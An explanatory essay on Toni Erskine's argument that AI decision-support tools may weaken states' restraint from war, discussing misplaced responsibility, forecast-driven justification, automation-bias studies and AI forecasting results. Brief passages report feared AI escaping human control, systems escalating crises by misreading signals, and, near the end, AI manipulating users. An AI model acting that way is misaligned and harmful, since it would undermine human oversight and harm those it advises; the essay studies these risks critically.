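# Toni Erskine's "Before Algorithmic Armageddon" on AI and restraint in the decision to go to war

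## What the article asks, and why it looks at the decision to go to war

"Before Algorithmic Armageddon" is a 2024 article by the political theorist Toni Erskine in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*. Erskine asks what happens when software supplies some of the advice a government uses to decide whether to go to war, leaving aside the weapons soldiers use once a war has begun. She argues that such software, even in its current forms, could make states less likely to hold back from war. Leaders may come to treat the machine as responsible for the decision, and they may take its forecasts as settling whether a war is justified.

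Erskine is Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University (ANU). Her research lies between international relations and moral and political philosophy, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Professor Toni Erskine*. She studies, among other things, whether formal organisations such as states can themselves bear duties and blame. She is sceptical about extending that status to AI systems.

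Erskine had already used the main title for a public lecture. On 28 November 2023 she gave the John Gee Memorial Lecture, an annual ANU event that honours an Australian diplomat and disarmament specialist. The flyer, Australian National University's *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2023), has the subtitle "The Immediate Risks of AI in War". The lecture was broader than the article. Its abstract, posted by the university, covers autonomous weapons and targeting algorithms as well as advice on whether to fight. Her June 2024 conference paper, also called *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), kept much of the wording but left out the weapons and dealt only with the decision to resort to force.

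All this work belongs to a research project that Erskine led from 2022 to 2025. The Australian Department of Defence paid for it, as the project's policy report, Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), acknowledges. The article appeared in a special issue that came out of the project, which Erskine edited with Steven E. Miller, a security scholar at Harvard. In the introduction to that issue, Erskine and Miller, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, named four "complications" that they expected AI to bring to such decisions. They restated them two years later, in the introduction to a second collection (Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*):

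1. Machines displace human judgement. Deterrence assumes that the other side has human fears and human ways of signalling that it wants to back down. A system that cannot interpret such a signal may escalate a crisis that nobody meant to escalate.
2. People defer to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and not look for evidence against it, and people who defer for long enough lose the skill to do otherwise.
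3. Machine-learning systems are opaque. A state that cannot trace how it came to choose war will struggle to justify the choice to its citizens or to other states.
4. Organisations change when they adopt these systems, and the faults they already have may get worse.

Erskine's own article has most to do with the second.

### The claim in the title

"Algorithmic Armageddon" is the catastrophe some people fear from future AI, in which machines surpass human abilities, escape human control and perhaps end humanity. Erskine is interested in what comes before that. In the lecture abstract, she wrote that this "future-focused fear obscures a grave and insidious challenge that is already here".

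The article claims that worry about the distant danger draws attention away from tools already in use, which could be true even if that danger is real. Erskine and Miller repeat the concern in 2026, citing the 2024 article, but they do not try to measure whether worry about one reduces attention to the other.

People who take the long-range danger seriously can reasonably reply that present and future risks both deserve attention. A government can work on both at once, some precautions help with both (such as keeping officials able to question and overrule a system), and work on an irreversible catastrophe should begin before it happens. Future risks can also become present ones quickly. ChatGPT was a year old when Erskine gave her lecture, and by 2026 American forces were using a commercial language model inside their main targeting platform.

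Erskine and Miller concede that existing AI could add to an existential threat through nuclear weapons, since a leader deciding whether to use them may rely heavily on machine-produced analysis. The priority claim is probably the most disputable part of the title, but Erskine's two arguments about restraint would be just as strong without it.

### The rules on starting a war

The ethics and law of war separate whether a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from how it may fight (*jus in bello*). The Iran war of 2026 illustrates the difference. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli attack, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Whether the attackers took enough care over that target is a question of *jus in bello*. Even if they had hit only military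 targets, there would still be the *jus ad bellum* question of whether they had any right to attack Iran that day.

The ethical side of *jus ad bellum* comes from the just war tradition, a body of argument that has developed over centuries. In this tradition, a war must have a just cause, be a last resort, and have a reasonable chance of success, and the harm it does must not outweigh the good it aims to achieve.

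The United Nations Charter of 1945 is the basis for the legal limits on going to war. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against one another's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force. In 2005 the UN's members endorsed a "responsibility to protect" populations from genocide and similar crimes. That agreement is not legally binding, but the Council can authorise intervention on those grounds.

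Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes the range of views. Various states and scholars accept force before an attack has landed if the need to respond leaves "no moment for deliberation", as the American secretary of state Daniel Webster put it in a letter of 1842. Some would also let a state act in the last feasible window before a serious threat becomes an attack, even if the attack is not imminent. Strict readers of the UN Charter reject both positions. Anticipatory self-defence matters a good deal for Erskine because a state that invokes it is relying on a forecast.

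Erskine treats these rules as international norms of restraint, meaning widely accepted principles that require states to hold back from war except under strict conditions. States have internalized these norms as standards for themselves and for one another. Part of the evidence is that when states break them, they hide the act, excuse it or try to justify it. Erskine and Miller point to Russia's justifications over Ukraine and Israel's over Gaza. Erskine worries that states could continue to profess the norms sincerely while complying with them less.

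### Two ways for AI to enter the decision

Deeks, Lubell and Murray raised the question before Erskine did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018), which introduced their paper to a wider audience, Deeks described it as the first project on AI in the resort to force that the three knew of. Erskine and Miller list it among the pioneering exceptions to a general neglect of the subject. Deeks and her colleagues had already asked whether an official would be willing to overrule a machine's recommendation, and had drawn the distinction Erskine relies on, between systems that respond by themselves and systems that inform people.

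In automated self-defence, a state lets a system respond to an attack without waiting for a person. Cyber defence is the most likely setting, because attacks arrive faster than anyone can react. A program's strike on the attacker's computers might legally count as a use of force. Erskine and Miller also consider autonomous vehicles, in the air or under water, whose encounters escalate into a conflict that neither state intended.

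Erskine's article concentrates on decision-support systems, in which software gives predictions or recommendations and people still make the final decision. These systems look less dangerous than ones that make the decision themselves, which is one reason to examine them. Governments have answered the fear of automated war by promising to keep a human in charge. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the same principle in November 2024. But with decision support a human is already in charge, so the pledge doesn't solve the problem. The outcome then depends on whether that person checks the output and still regards the decision as their own.

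Diplomats, too, have mostly focused on weapons. Fifty-one countries signed a political declaration on military AI in November 2023, which Erskine and Miller read as covering weapons systems and the law on conduct in war. After a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a document that lists a lower threshold for conflict as a risk. Erskine and Miller see this as a first sign of change.

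This software mostly relies on machine learning, in which a model derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. To forecast attacks, engineers might collect many past situations, describe each one in data (troop movements, satellite images, the tone of the local press) and record what happened next. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs for those past cases come close to the recorded outcomes. Given a new situation, the model estimates how likely an attack is, based on patterns the situation shares with the old ones. The same technique can be used for diagnosis, which here means sorting a confused set of signs into a category such as "preparations for an invasion". In both uses, the model provides correlations without explaining why a particular government would attack at a particular time. Large language models,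 the kind behind ChatGPT, apply the method to text and learn to predict what is likely to come next.

How well this works for war depends on the record of past cases. In 2018 Deeks and colleagues thought it unclear whether enough accurate historical data existed, partly because much of the record was not in electronic form. There are also few invasions of one state by another to learn from, whereas insurgents may mount hundreds of raids in a year.

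Two reported trials support this to some degree. Between 2019 and 2021, American special forces intelligence officers and Silicon Valley contractors built a model called Raven Sentry, which used weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images to forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. It reportedly reached 70 per cent accuracy, but that figure is hard to judge without the false alarm rate. The consultancy Rhombus Power says its models anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. Such a forecast would be much closer to the kind of judgement Erskine has in mind, but the company is describing its own product, and one success shows little about how often such a system would raise false alarms.

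### How far AI has entered these decisions

Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable". They cite AI's spread in courts, hospitals and cockpits, each state's fear that its rivals will get ahead, and, by 2026, technology companies' commercial interest in military work. In the same article they concede that the prediction "remains speculative". That seems more accurate than "inevitable", a word Deeks and colleagues had also used in 2018, because a hospital's reliance on diagnostic software is weak evidence about what a president or a cabinet will do.

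There is better evidence that AI influences the decision to go to war indirectly. Intelligence agencies have used machine learning for years, and their analysis reaches the people who make that decision. Deeks and colleagues thought machine learning was probably already informing decisions on force more than people realized, though several steps away from national leaders.

From late 2024 the companies that make the leading language models moved into this field. That November Anthropic joined with the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised to help officials "in their decision-making processes". In the same month Meta opened its Llama models to national security agencies, and the company Scale AI built a version for military planners. In December OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril.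 A year later the US military launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, which included a version of Google's Gemini. Erskine and Miller take these agreements as a sign that the tools for advising on war are now being put in place. This reading is partly justified, because the agreements give officials access to the models, but they are not evidence that anyone has asked a model whether to start a war.

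The Iran war is the obvious place to look for such a case, but the public information about AI in that war concerns how the United States fought it. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes this use in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, from November 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning within it. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in thirty-eight days. AI also cut the time threat warnings took to reach aircrews from twenty or thirty minutes to a few seconds. O'Connor describes the same targeting systems and quotes the former American official Steven Feldstein, who says that such systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success.

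No published account shows that an AI model recommended starting the war, advised against it, or supplied the forecast on which President Trump relied. Commentators on that choice focus more on the leader than on the tools. *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* (O'Neill, 2026) attributes the failure at each stage to the president's decision-making rather than to the intelligence agencies' analysis. If that is right, too much deference to analysis, whether from people or machines, was hardly the problem in this case. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns of a different problem, that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". A president in that position would become surer of an existing view rather than defer to the AI.

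The silence is weak evidence either way, because governments deliberate about war in secret and an AI-generated assessment could reach a leader unlabelled in an ordinary briefing. The silence may also last for years. Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, and the official inquiry into that decision did not publish its report until 2016.

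## Misplaced responsibility, or treating a machine as answerable for war

An inquiry like Britain's into Iraq assumes that somebody can answer for the decision to go to war. Erskine first argues that leaders who take advice from AI may stop seeing themselves as answerable for it. She calls this misplaced responsibility, the false belief that an AI tool can carry duties that remain with leaders and states. A cabinet that holds this belief may fail to check whether a war is justified, because it assumes the machine already has.

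### What it takes to have a duty

The argument rests on a theory about which actors can have duties. Erskine develops the theory in a longer companion to the 2024 article, published in the *Review of International Studies*. Her policy brief in the Australian National University report lists both papers as its basis. She defines a moral agent as an actor that can deliberate, understand its actions and their likely results, weigh its reasons and act on them. A government that starts an unjust war is still a moral agent in this sense, which is why it makes sense to blame it. Blame also requires that the agent was free to do otherwise, so we might excuse a soldier who was forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian.

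Individual people, whom Erskine calls flesh-and-blood moral agents, are the familiar case. They qualify despite patchy knowledge, unpredictable emotions and limited reasoning, so the standard can't be very high, although small children don't meet it.

Formal organisations can meet it too, and Erskine calls those that do institutional moral agents. Such an organisation has an identity beyond that of its members that lasts over time, and it thinks of itself as a unit. It also has a procedure for making and reviewing decisions, and the means to carry them out. Most states qualify, as do many companies and, at least at times, alliances such as NATO. The G7 does not, because it has no formal procedure for deciding as a body. Any duty people assign to it falls on its member states.

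A synthetic moral agent would be a machine that met the same standard. Erskine thinks that none exists and leaves open whether one could. She requires "reflexive" autonomy, which means that the machine could examine the programming that guides it, reject or rewrite it, and act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and fire on a target without a person's involvement, but its designers and operators chose the purposes it serves. Erskine doesn't require consciousness or feelings, since that would exclude states, which have neither.

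A moral agent of restraint is a moral agent with some influence over whether a war begins or how soldiers fight it. Presidents and states qualify, as do most adult citizens of liberal democracies, who can vote and protest, but the software that advises a president does not.

Erskine describes two ways of misplacing responsibility in war. She thinks people already make the first mistake when they treat existing tools as moral agents. The second would arise if engineers built a synthetic moral agent and people expected it to show restraint for the same reasons humans do. It might be unable to do so. It would feel no pain, so it would have no personal stake in rules that limit suffering, and it might have no fellow feeling for an enemy. Her warning about current decisions on war concerns only the first mistake.

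### How restraint could lapse

The argument about existing tools runs as follows:

1. The norms that limit war impose duties. A duty has force only if it falls on an agent that can carry it out and take the blame for failing.
2. Current AI systems are not such agents.
3. People tend to defer to computer outputs, and they read human qualities such as judgement into machines.
4. Leaders who rely on AI advice may therefore come to feel that the duty to hold back, or part of it, has passed to the machine.
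5. Nobody then carries out the duty, though everyone involved still believes in the norm.

The argument depends mostly on the step from deferring to a machine to feeling that some of one's responsibility has shifted to it. A leader can defer to an adviser and still feel fully responsible, as a doctor may after trusting a blood test. Erskine expects more than deference because responsibility is a burden that people like to put down. Governments do this when they call on "the international community" to stop a massacre, since no such body exists that could act. People also tend to feel that a shared burden is lighter, but if a minister shares responsibility with a machine, nobody takes on the part the minister gives up. Erskine borrows a phrase for this from the engineer Mary Cummings, who warned that automation can become a "moral buffer" between people and their own actions.

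People readily see a machine as more than a tool. Erskine recounts the test of a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect, which lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept crawling. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. People are even more prone to this mistake with language models, because the models write as if they were deliberating. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Its participants judged the part of an AI system that acts as an agent to be more of a cause than the language model inside it. But calling something a cause, as we do with ice on the road after an accident, is not the same as holding it responsible.

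Suppose a government's software estimates that a neighbour will probably attack within three days, and ranks an air strike on the neighbour's bases above every other option. The intelligence chief passes the ranking to the cabinet. The defence minister assumes that a system that compared so many options must have included diplomacy. The attorney general takes the forecast as proof that the threat is imminent. The prime minister sees that the others agree and approves the strike. All of them believe that war must be a last resort, but nobody has called the neighbour's government to find out whether it would back down, because each of them assumed that the system had dealt with that question.

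### How this differs from a responsibility gap

If an inquiry later found the strike unjustified, it could blame the prime minister, the ministers and the state, because they had the authority to decide and could have asked more questions. This separates Erskine's worry from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. A typical example is a weapon that learns from experience and then does something that its makers and users could neither foresee nor prevent. In the situation that worries Erskine, the responsible parties exist but wrongly feel excused. The cabinet's story might become a responsibility gap if, for example, the software launched the strike by itself after an intruder had corrupted its data in a way that no reasonable precaution would have caught.

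Misplaced responsibility can be hard to distinguish from a responsibility gap, though. The ministers' sincere mistake about the machine might be an excuse, which Isserow (2024) describes as something that cuts or weakens the connection between doing wrong and being responsible for it. Whether it is one depends on a dispute that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* introduces, over whether people must be aware that they are acting wrongly to deserve blame, or need only be capable of becoming aware. If blame requires awareness, a thoroughly mistaken cabinet might escape some of it, and Erskine's case would be closer to a responsibility gap. The other view suits her better and seems more plausible for a government, because ministers can ask what their software does and have staff to find out.

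A leader may also know who is responsible and still blame the software. Erskine mentions this use of machines as scapegoats, but it does not depend on a false belief, so correcting leaders' beliefs would not stop it.

### Do people defer to machines?

The evidence on deference comes mostly from tasks far simpler than a decision about war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

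How often people switched after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Because the AI was often right, switching was not always a mistake, so these rates measure reliance more than automation bias.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated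 rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that, partly because the public had answered three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The researchers say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals, 516 and 1,592, are about what one would get by counting every easy round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed. If they did count all those rounds, someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as rejecting the AI.

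The comparison between human and machine advisers matters more for Erskine's argument. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), and the public's rates were also close (11.1 and 12.1 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that AI advice carries more authority than human advice. Erskine's argument may hold even so, because a minister who relies equally on either can share some of the blame for bad advice with a human analyst but not with software.

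The evidence on officers nearer to strategic decisions is mixed. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of the AI systems described to respondents to find out which ones change their answers. Summarizing the results in the Australian National University report, Lushenko writes that soldiers generally trust AI, depending on factors such as non-lethal use, precision, human oversight and international regulation. But Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, had reported that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal rival. Both results concern stated attitudes, and an officer who says in a survey that oversight matters may still approve a recommendation without scrutinizing it.

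The strongest evidence against Erskine's premise about deference comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. If people grow more reluctant to follow a machine as the stakes rise, they should be very reluctant to follow one when deciding whether to start a war.

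Distrust of a machine doesn't always favour restraint, though, because its recommendation may be against force. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A president who dismissed a correct forecast that no attack was coming could make the same kind of error.

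None of these studies tested heads of government. Horowitz and Kahn describe aircraft identification as a job for fairly junior personnel, not White House officials. A president usually has more than ten seconds, several advisers who may disagree, and no guide that gives the answer. More important, the experiments measured whether people followed or trusted AI, not whether they felt less responsible afterwards, so there is least evidence for the step on which Erskine's argument most depends.

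### Does the argument need AI to lack understanding?

In her policy brief, Erskine calls the outputs of AI systems "data-driven guesses" and writes that the systems lack understanding, self-reflection and judgement. Erskine and Miller argue that language models "always make things up" because they only predict text, and that the result sometimes happens to match reality.

That description fits poorly by late 2026. AI systems now produce new mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, and they finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also train models on whether their answers are correct, not only on which words usually follow which. A long proof that passes such a check is not a lucky guess. Whether this amounts to understanding depends partly on what the word means. Present systems have a good deal of understanding in some fields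 if it means using and connecting ideas reliably, but skill at proofs can't settle the matter if it requires conscious experience.

Judgement about war is a harder case for AI than mathematics. A developer can check a proof, but not a claim that war was the last resort, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a system would judge a crisis well.

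Erskine's argument needs only the claim that current AI cannot answer for a war, which is weaker than the claim that AI understands nothing. Current AI holds no public office, and it cannot stand trial or make amends. A human adviser who understood a crisis better than anyone in the cabinet would share the blame for bad advice, but the prime minister would still have to answer for the war, because the prime minister has the power to decide. The prime minister would also have to answer for it if the adviser were a machine, however intelligent. Erskine's test of reflexive autonomy is also closer to the claim about answering for a war than to the one about understanding. A current model can criticise its own answer and try again, but the company that trains it chooses its aims.

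The weaker claim would also keep her warning credible for longer. Officials who have been taught that AI understands nothing will eventually use a system that plainly reasons well, and they may then conclude that the warning about responsibility is out of date too.

### Whether states are moral agents

Erskine places the main duty to hold back from war on the state, but some people doubt that a state can have duties. It has no conscience, and punishing it usually means punishing citizens who may have opposed the war. On this view, calling a state guilty is just a short way of saying that people are guilty.

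She replies that an organisation can reach a decision that differs from what its members think. In a cabinet of three, for example, ministers A and B might think that an attack is imminent, while A and C think that the peaceful options have run out. Only A believes both, so only A favours war. But if the cabinet votes on the two claims separately, each passes by two to one, and the cabinet's procedure commits it to a war that two of its three members think unjustified. It's hard to describe that decision without mentioning the cabinet as a body. Whether the body also deserves blame is a separate question, and Erskine's answer relies on the state's ability to review its own conduct.

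A reader who rejects the idea that states are moral agents can keep most of the argument, because presidents and ministers are moral agents on almost any view, and they can wrongly feel excused. But such a reader would have no good answer to who is responsible when many officials each contributed a little to a war and none did enough to deserve serious blame. With no state to hold responsible, those cases would become responsibility gaps.

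### When refusing AI is the moral failing

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, Filler largely agrees with Erskine's argument. If AI seems to leave nobody accountable, Filler argues, institutions have let that happen through choice or negligence, and the technology is no excuse. A navy captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened, and a commander who relies on software is in the same position.

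But Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong. The chapter applies the idea of "dirty hands", the moral burden that leaders carry when even a justified choice does harm. A commander might choose a slower or less discriminating human process when a tightly constrained AI system could reasonably have spared civilians. That commander, Filler writes, "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention". Filler mainly discusses how armies fight, but the point carries over to the decision to go to war. A government might start a needless war because it refused to consult a system that would have recognised a neighbour's troop movements as an exercise.

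Erskine can accept this, since she doesn't argue for keeping AI out of these decisions. She grants in her brief that AI could improve analysis and foresight. She also holds that when a tool lets leaders know and do more, others may fairly expect more of them. A government might then have a duty to consult a good system, and more to answer for afterwards.

She could still dispute how often that duty arises. Filler's commander has reason to think the AI option is more precise. A government deciding on war will seldom have equally good reason to trust a forecast, because there are few past invasions to test it against.

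## Predicted permissibility, or treating a forecast as proof that war is justified

In her brief in the Australian National University report, Erskine uses "predicted permissibility" for the risk that AI systems will insert "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into judgements about going to war. Singularity here means a single answer, not the runaway AI that the word often refers to. A prime minister can accept full responsibility for a war and still be wrong to think it justified, because the forecast behind the decision was weaker proof than it seemed.

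### Why the rules on war depend on forecasts

A government deciding whether it may go to war has to predict what will happen, unlike a criminal court, which mostly judges what someone has already done. Each of the main principles of *jus ad bellum* requires a different prediction.

The case for anticipatory self-defence depends on what an adversary will do. Troops gathering near a border may be about to invade, but they may also be on exercise, or there to back up a threat that their government doesn't mean to carry out. The adversary's leaders may not have decided yet. States that want to intervene abroad to stop a massacre have a similar problem, since people may already be dead by the time there is proof.

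To show that war is a last resort, a government has to judge what would happen if it kept trying peaceful means. Past wars give an AI model few clear answers to learn from, because states that attack never find out whether further peaceful efforts would have worked.

Judging whether a war is proportionate requires forecasts of the harm it would do and of the harm that would follow from staying out. Weighing these harms against each other is a moral judgement. A cabinet that has a casualty estimate must still decide how many deaths would be too many to prevent the loss of a province.

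The chance of success depends on factors such as the enemy's determination and how long allies will help. It also depends on the aim, because a country may be likely to survive an invasion but unlikely to win back all the land it has lost.

### From a forecast to a permission

Erskine's argument starts with a model's output, such as "attack likely within three days". This output may summarize past cases fairly, but it can leave out whatever is new about the current crisis.

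Leaders then treat the output as settled and drop the alternatives. Erskine warns of two tendencies, deferring to a system's outputs and disregarding other possibilities, which correspond roughly to certainty and singularity. A report can have either fault without the other. One that puts the chance of attack at 60 per cent and discusses nothing else expresses uncertainty but gives the cabinet only one account of what is going on. Another might list four possible motives for the troop movements but state with too much confidence what the adversary would do in each case.

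A government that wants to strike first normally has to explain why it thinks an attack is imminent, what else it has tried, and why the harm would be worth it. Critics can dispute each reason. If leaders come to treat the forecast as the test of whether war is justified, they can meet that test by acting in line with the prediction. They may still sincerely believe that war should be a last resort, but their idea of what this requires has changed, which separates this argument from the one about misplaced responsibility. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will take a system's outputs for reasoned and even ethically considered judgements, which would make this shift easier.

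Erskine concludes that more wars will look permissible. This doesn't follow automatically, because a model can also predict that no attack is coming. The best reason to expect a bias towards war is that, under the existing rules, a state in doubt should hold back. False certainty that an attack is coming therefore removes an obstacle to war. If the state is instead falsely certain that no attack is coming, it mostly just holds back as it should have done anyway, though perhaps badly prepared.

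AI forecasts of a war's chance of success could either restrain states or encourage them to fight. Erica Harper, who leads research at the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian law and human rights, suggests that AI assessments might deter states from wars they can't win or would start over a grievance. Harper's example is Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which arose partly from a dispute over debt and an old quarrel over two islands. But a state with expansionist aims could use the same systems to look for wars it would win, and an accurate forecast would then make an unjust war more likely.

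### What an alarm is worth

A simple calculation shows how a good warning system can produce unwarranted certainty. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an attack is coming in 1 of every 50 crises, and that a system catches 90 per cent of real attacks but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other crises. Over 1,000 crises, the results would be:

| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
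|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, so an alarm means about a 16 per cent chance of attack. False alarms outnumber true ones because far more crises end without an attack than with one. The system is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, even though a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 980.

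The same system is more informative when it gives no warning. The chance of attack then falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which might help a worried government hold back.

A cabinet rarely looks at an alarm in isolation. If other evidence suggests that the crisis is of a kind that ends in attack half the time, the same alarm raises the chance of attack to 90 per cent. If crises of that kind end in attack one time in five, the figure is 69 per cent. The value of the alarm therefore depends heavily on which past crises the present one resembles, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. The other evidence must also be separate from what the model used. Otherwise an analyst may count the same troop movements twice, once directly and once through the model's response to them.

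Even if the 90 per cent forecast is well founded, the cabinet doesn't know whether it could prevent the attack peacefully. The same system might put the chance at 15 per cent if the government offered to pull back its own forces, in which case a strike would not be a last resort. The forecast also doesn't show that a strike would stop the attack, or that it would kill fewer people than the attack would. By striking, the government would also run a one in ten risk of starting a war with a neighbour that was never going to attack. Whether that risk is acceptable is a moral question, and the answer should depend on how terrible the attack would be and how long the government can safely wait.

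### Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power

The reported results of the two real trials need the same scrutiny. A 2024 press article reported that Raven Sentry was 70 per cent accurate in predicting when and where insurgents in Afghanistan would attack and how many people would die. That might mean that 70 per cent of the warnings were right, or that the model predicted 70 per cent of the attacks. In the invented example, the first figure would be 16 per cent and the second 90 per cent. The insurgents also attacked often, which makes warnings more reliable than they would be for a rare event such as an invasion.

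The claim about Ukraine comes from Rhombus Power's own representatives, who wrote in 2023 that its models had predicted Russia's invasion four months ahead and, about four weeks before it began, had estimated the start date "almost to the day". The models were trained on about ten years of data, beginning just before Russia's 2014 invasion of Crimea, to detect signs in logistics, weapons flows, financial dealings and the tone of news reports.

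Even if the claim is entirely true, a correct forecast may not justify attacking first. Suppose Ukraine had received the prediction in October 2021 and believed it. An attack four months away was not imminent, and there was still time for diplomacy, so on most readings of the law Ukraine could not legally have struck Russian forces first. It could have called up reserves, moved aircraft and asked allies for weapons. An early and accurate warning is most useful for preparations like these.

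### How well AI forecasts now

AI has become much better at general forecasting since these trials. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time.

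Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison is with an estimate of how they would do today. The institute acknowledges this. A contest between bots and professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus avoids this problem and has similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

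These results make it hard to dismiss AI forecasts as guesses, but a cabinet would be using them in less favourable conditions. On its platform questions, ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price, which already reflects what many people think. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters on the benchmark, and none reliably beat that price, nor did the superforecasters' median. In a secret crisis, there may be no such price to give the systems.

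A cabinet would also want to know whether the system is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90 per cent chance happen about nine times in ten. A good average score across many topics is encouraging, but it doesn't establish calibration for invasions, which are too rare to provide a quick check. Testing a model on old crises only partly solves this, because its training data may include how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably fix the problem. It also cites a 2025 study in which models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, as new evidence arrived. Newer models may do better, but this weakness would be serious in a crisis that changes by the hour.

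The largest gap is that AI is best tested on only one of the forecasts that a decision about war requires, such as whether a neighbour will attack. That is an ordinary forecasting question, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats the best humans on such questions. He lists conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if something else happened first, among the remaining challenges. Judging last resort, proportionality and chance of success requires conditional forecasts, such as whether the neighbour's allies would join the war if we struck. These are hard to score because nobody observes the results of the choice a government didn't make.

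### Could AI make these judgements better?

A system can give a range instead of a single confident answer, describe several ways a crisis might develop and identify the evidence that would change its forecast. Cassi's system already breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and runs several models before another model produces the final forecast. Its developers could show a cabinet where the models disagreed, which would do more to address singularity than a percentage alone.

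Better design answers much of Erskine's worry about what the system produces, but less of her worry about how leaders read it. Several offices may shorten a careful ten-page assessment to one line in a briefing before it reaches the prime minister. That also happens to intelligence reports written by people, so the remedy would have to cover how officials pass on advice.

Human forecasts of war are also poor. In February 2022 Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within hours or days of a Russian invasion. Leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to win quickly. In the Australian National University report, the philosopher Karina Vold argues that people overlook the benefits of AI that supports human thinking without replacing it. Such systems can help with memory, attention, planning and reasoning, and might prompt a commander to look for evidence against a favoured view.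 Vold also warns that these systems can manipulate users or weaken their moral skills, and she does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

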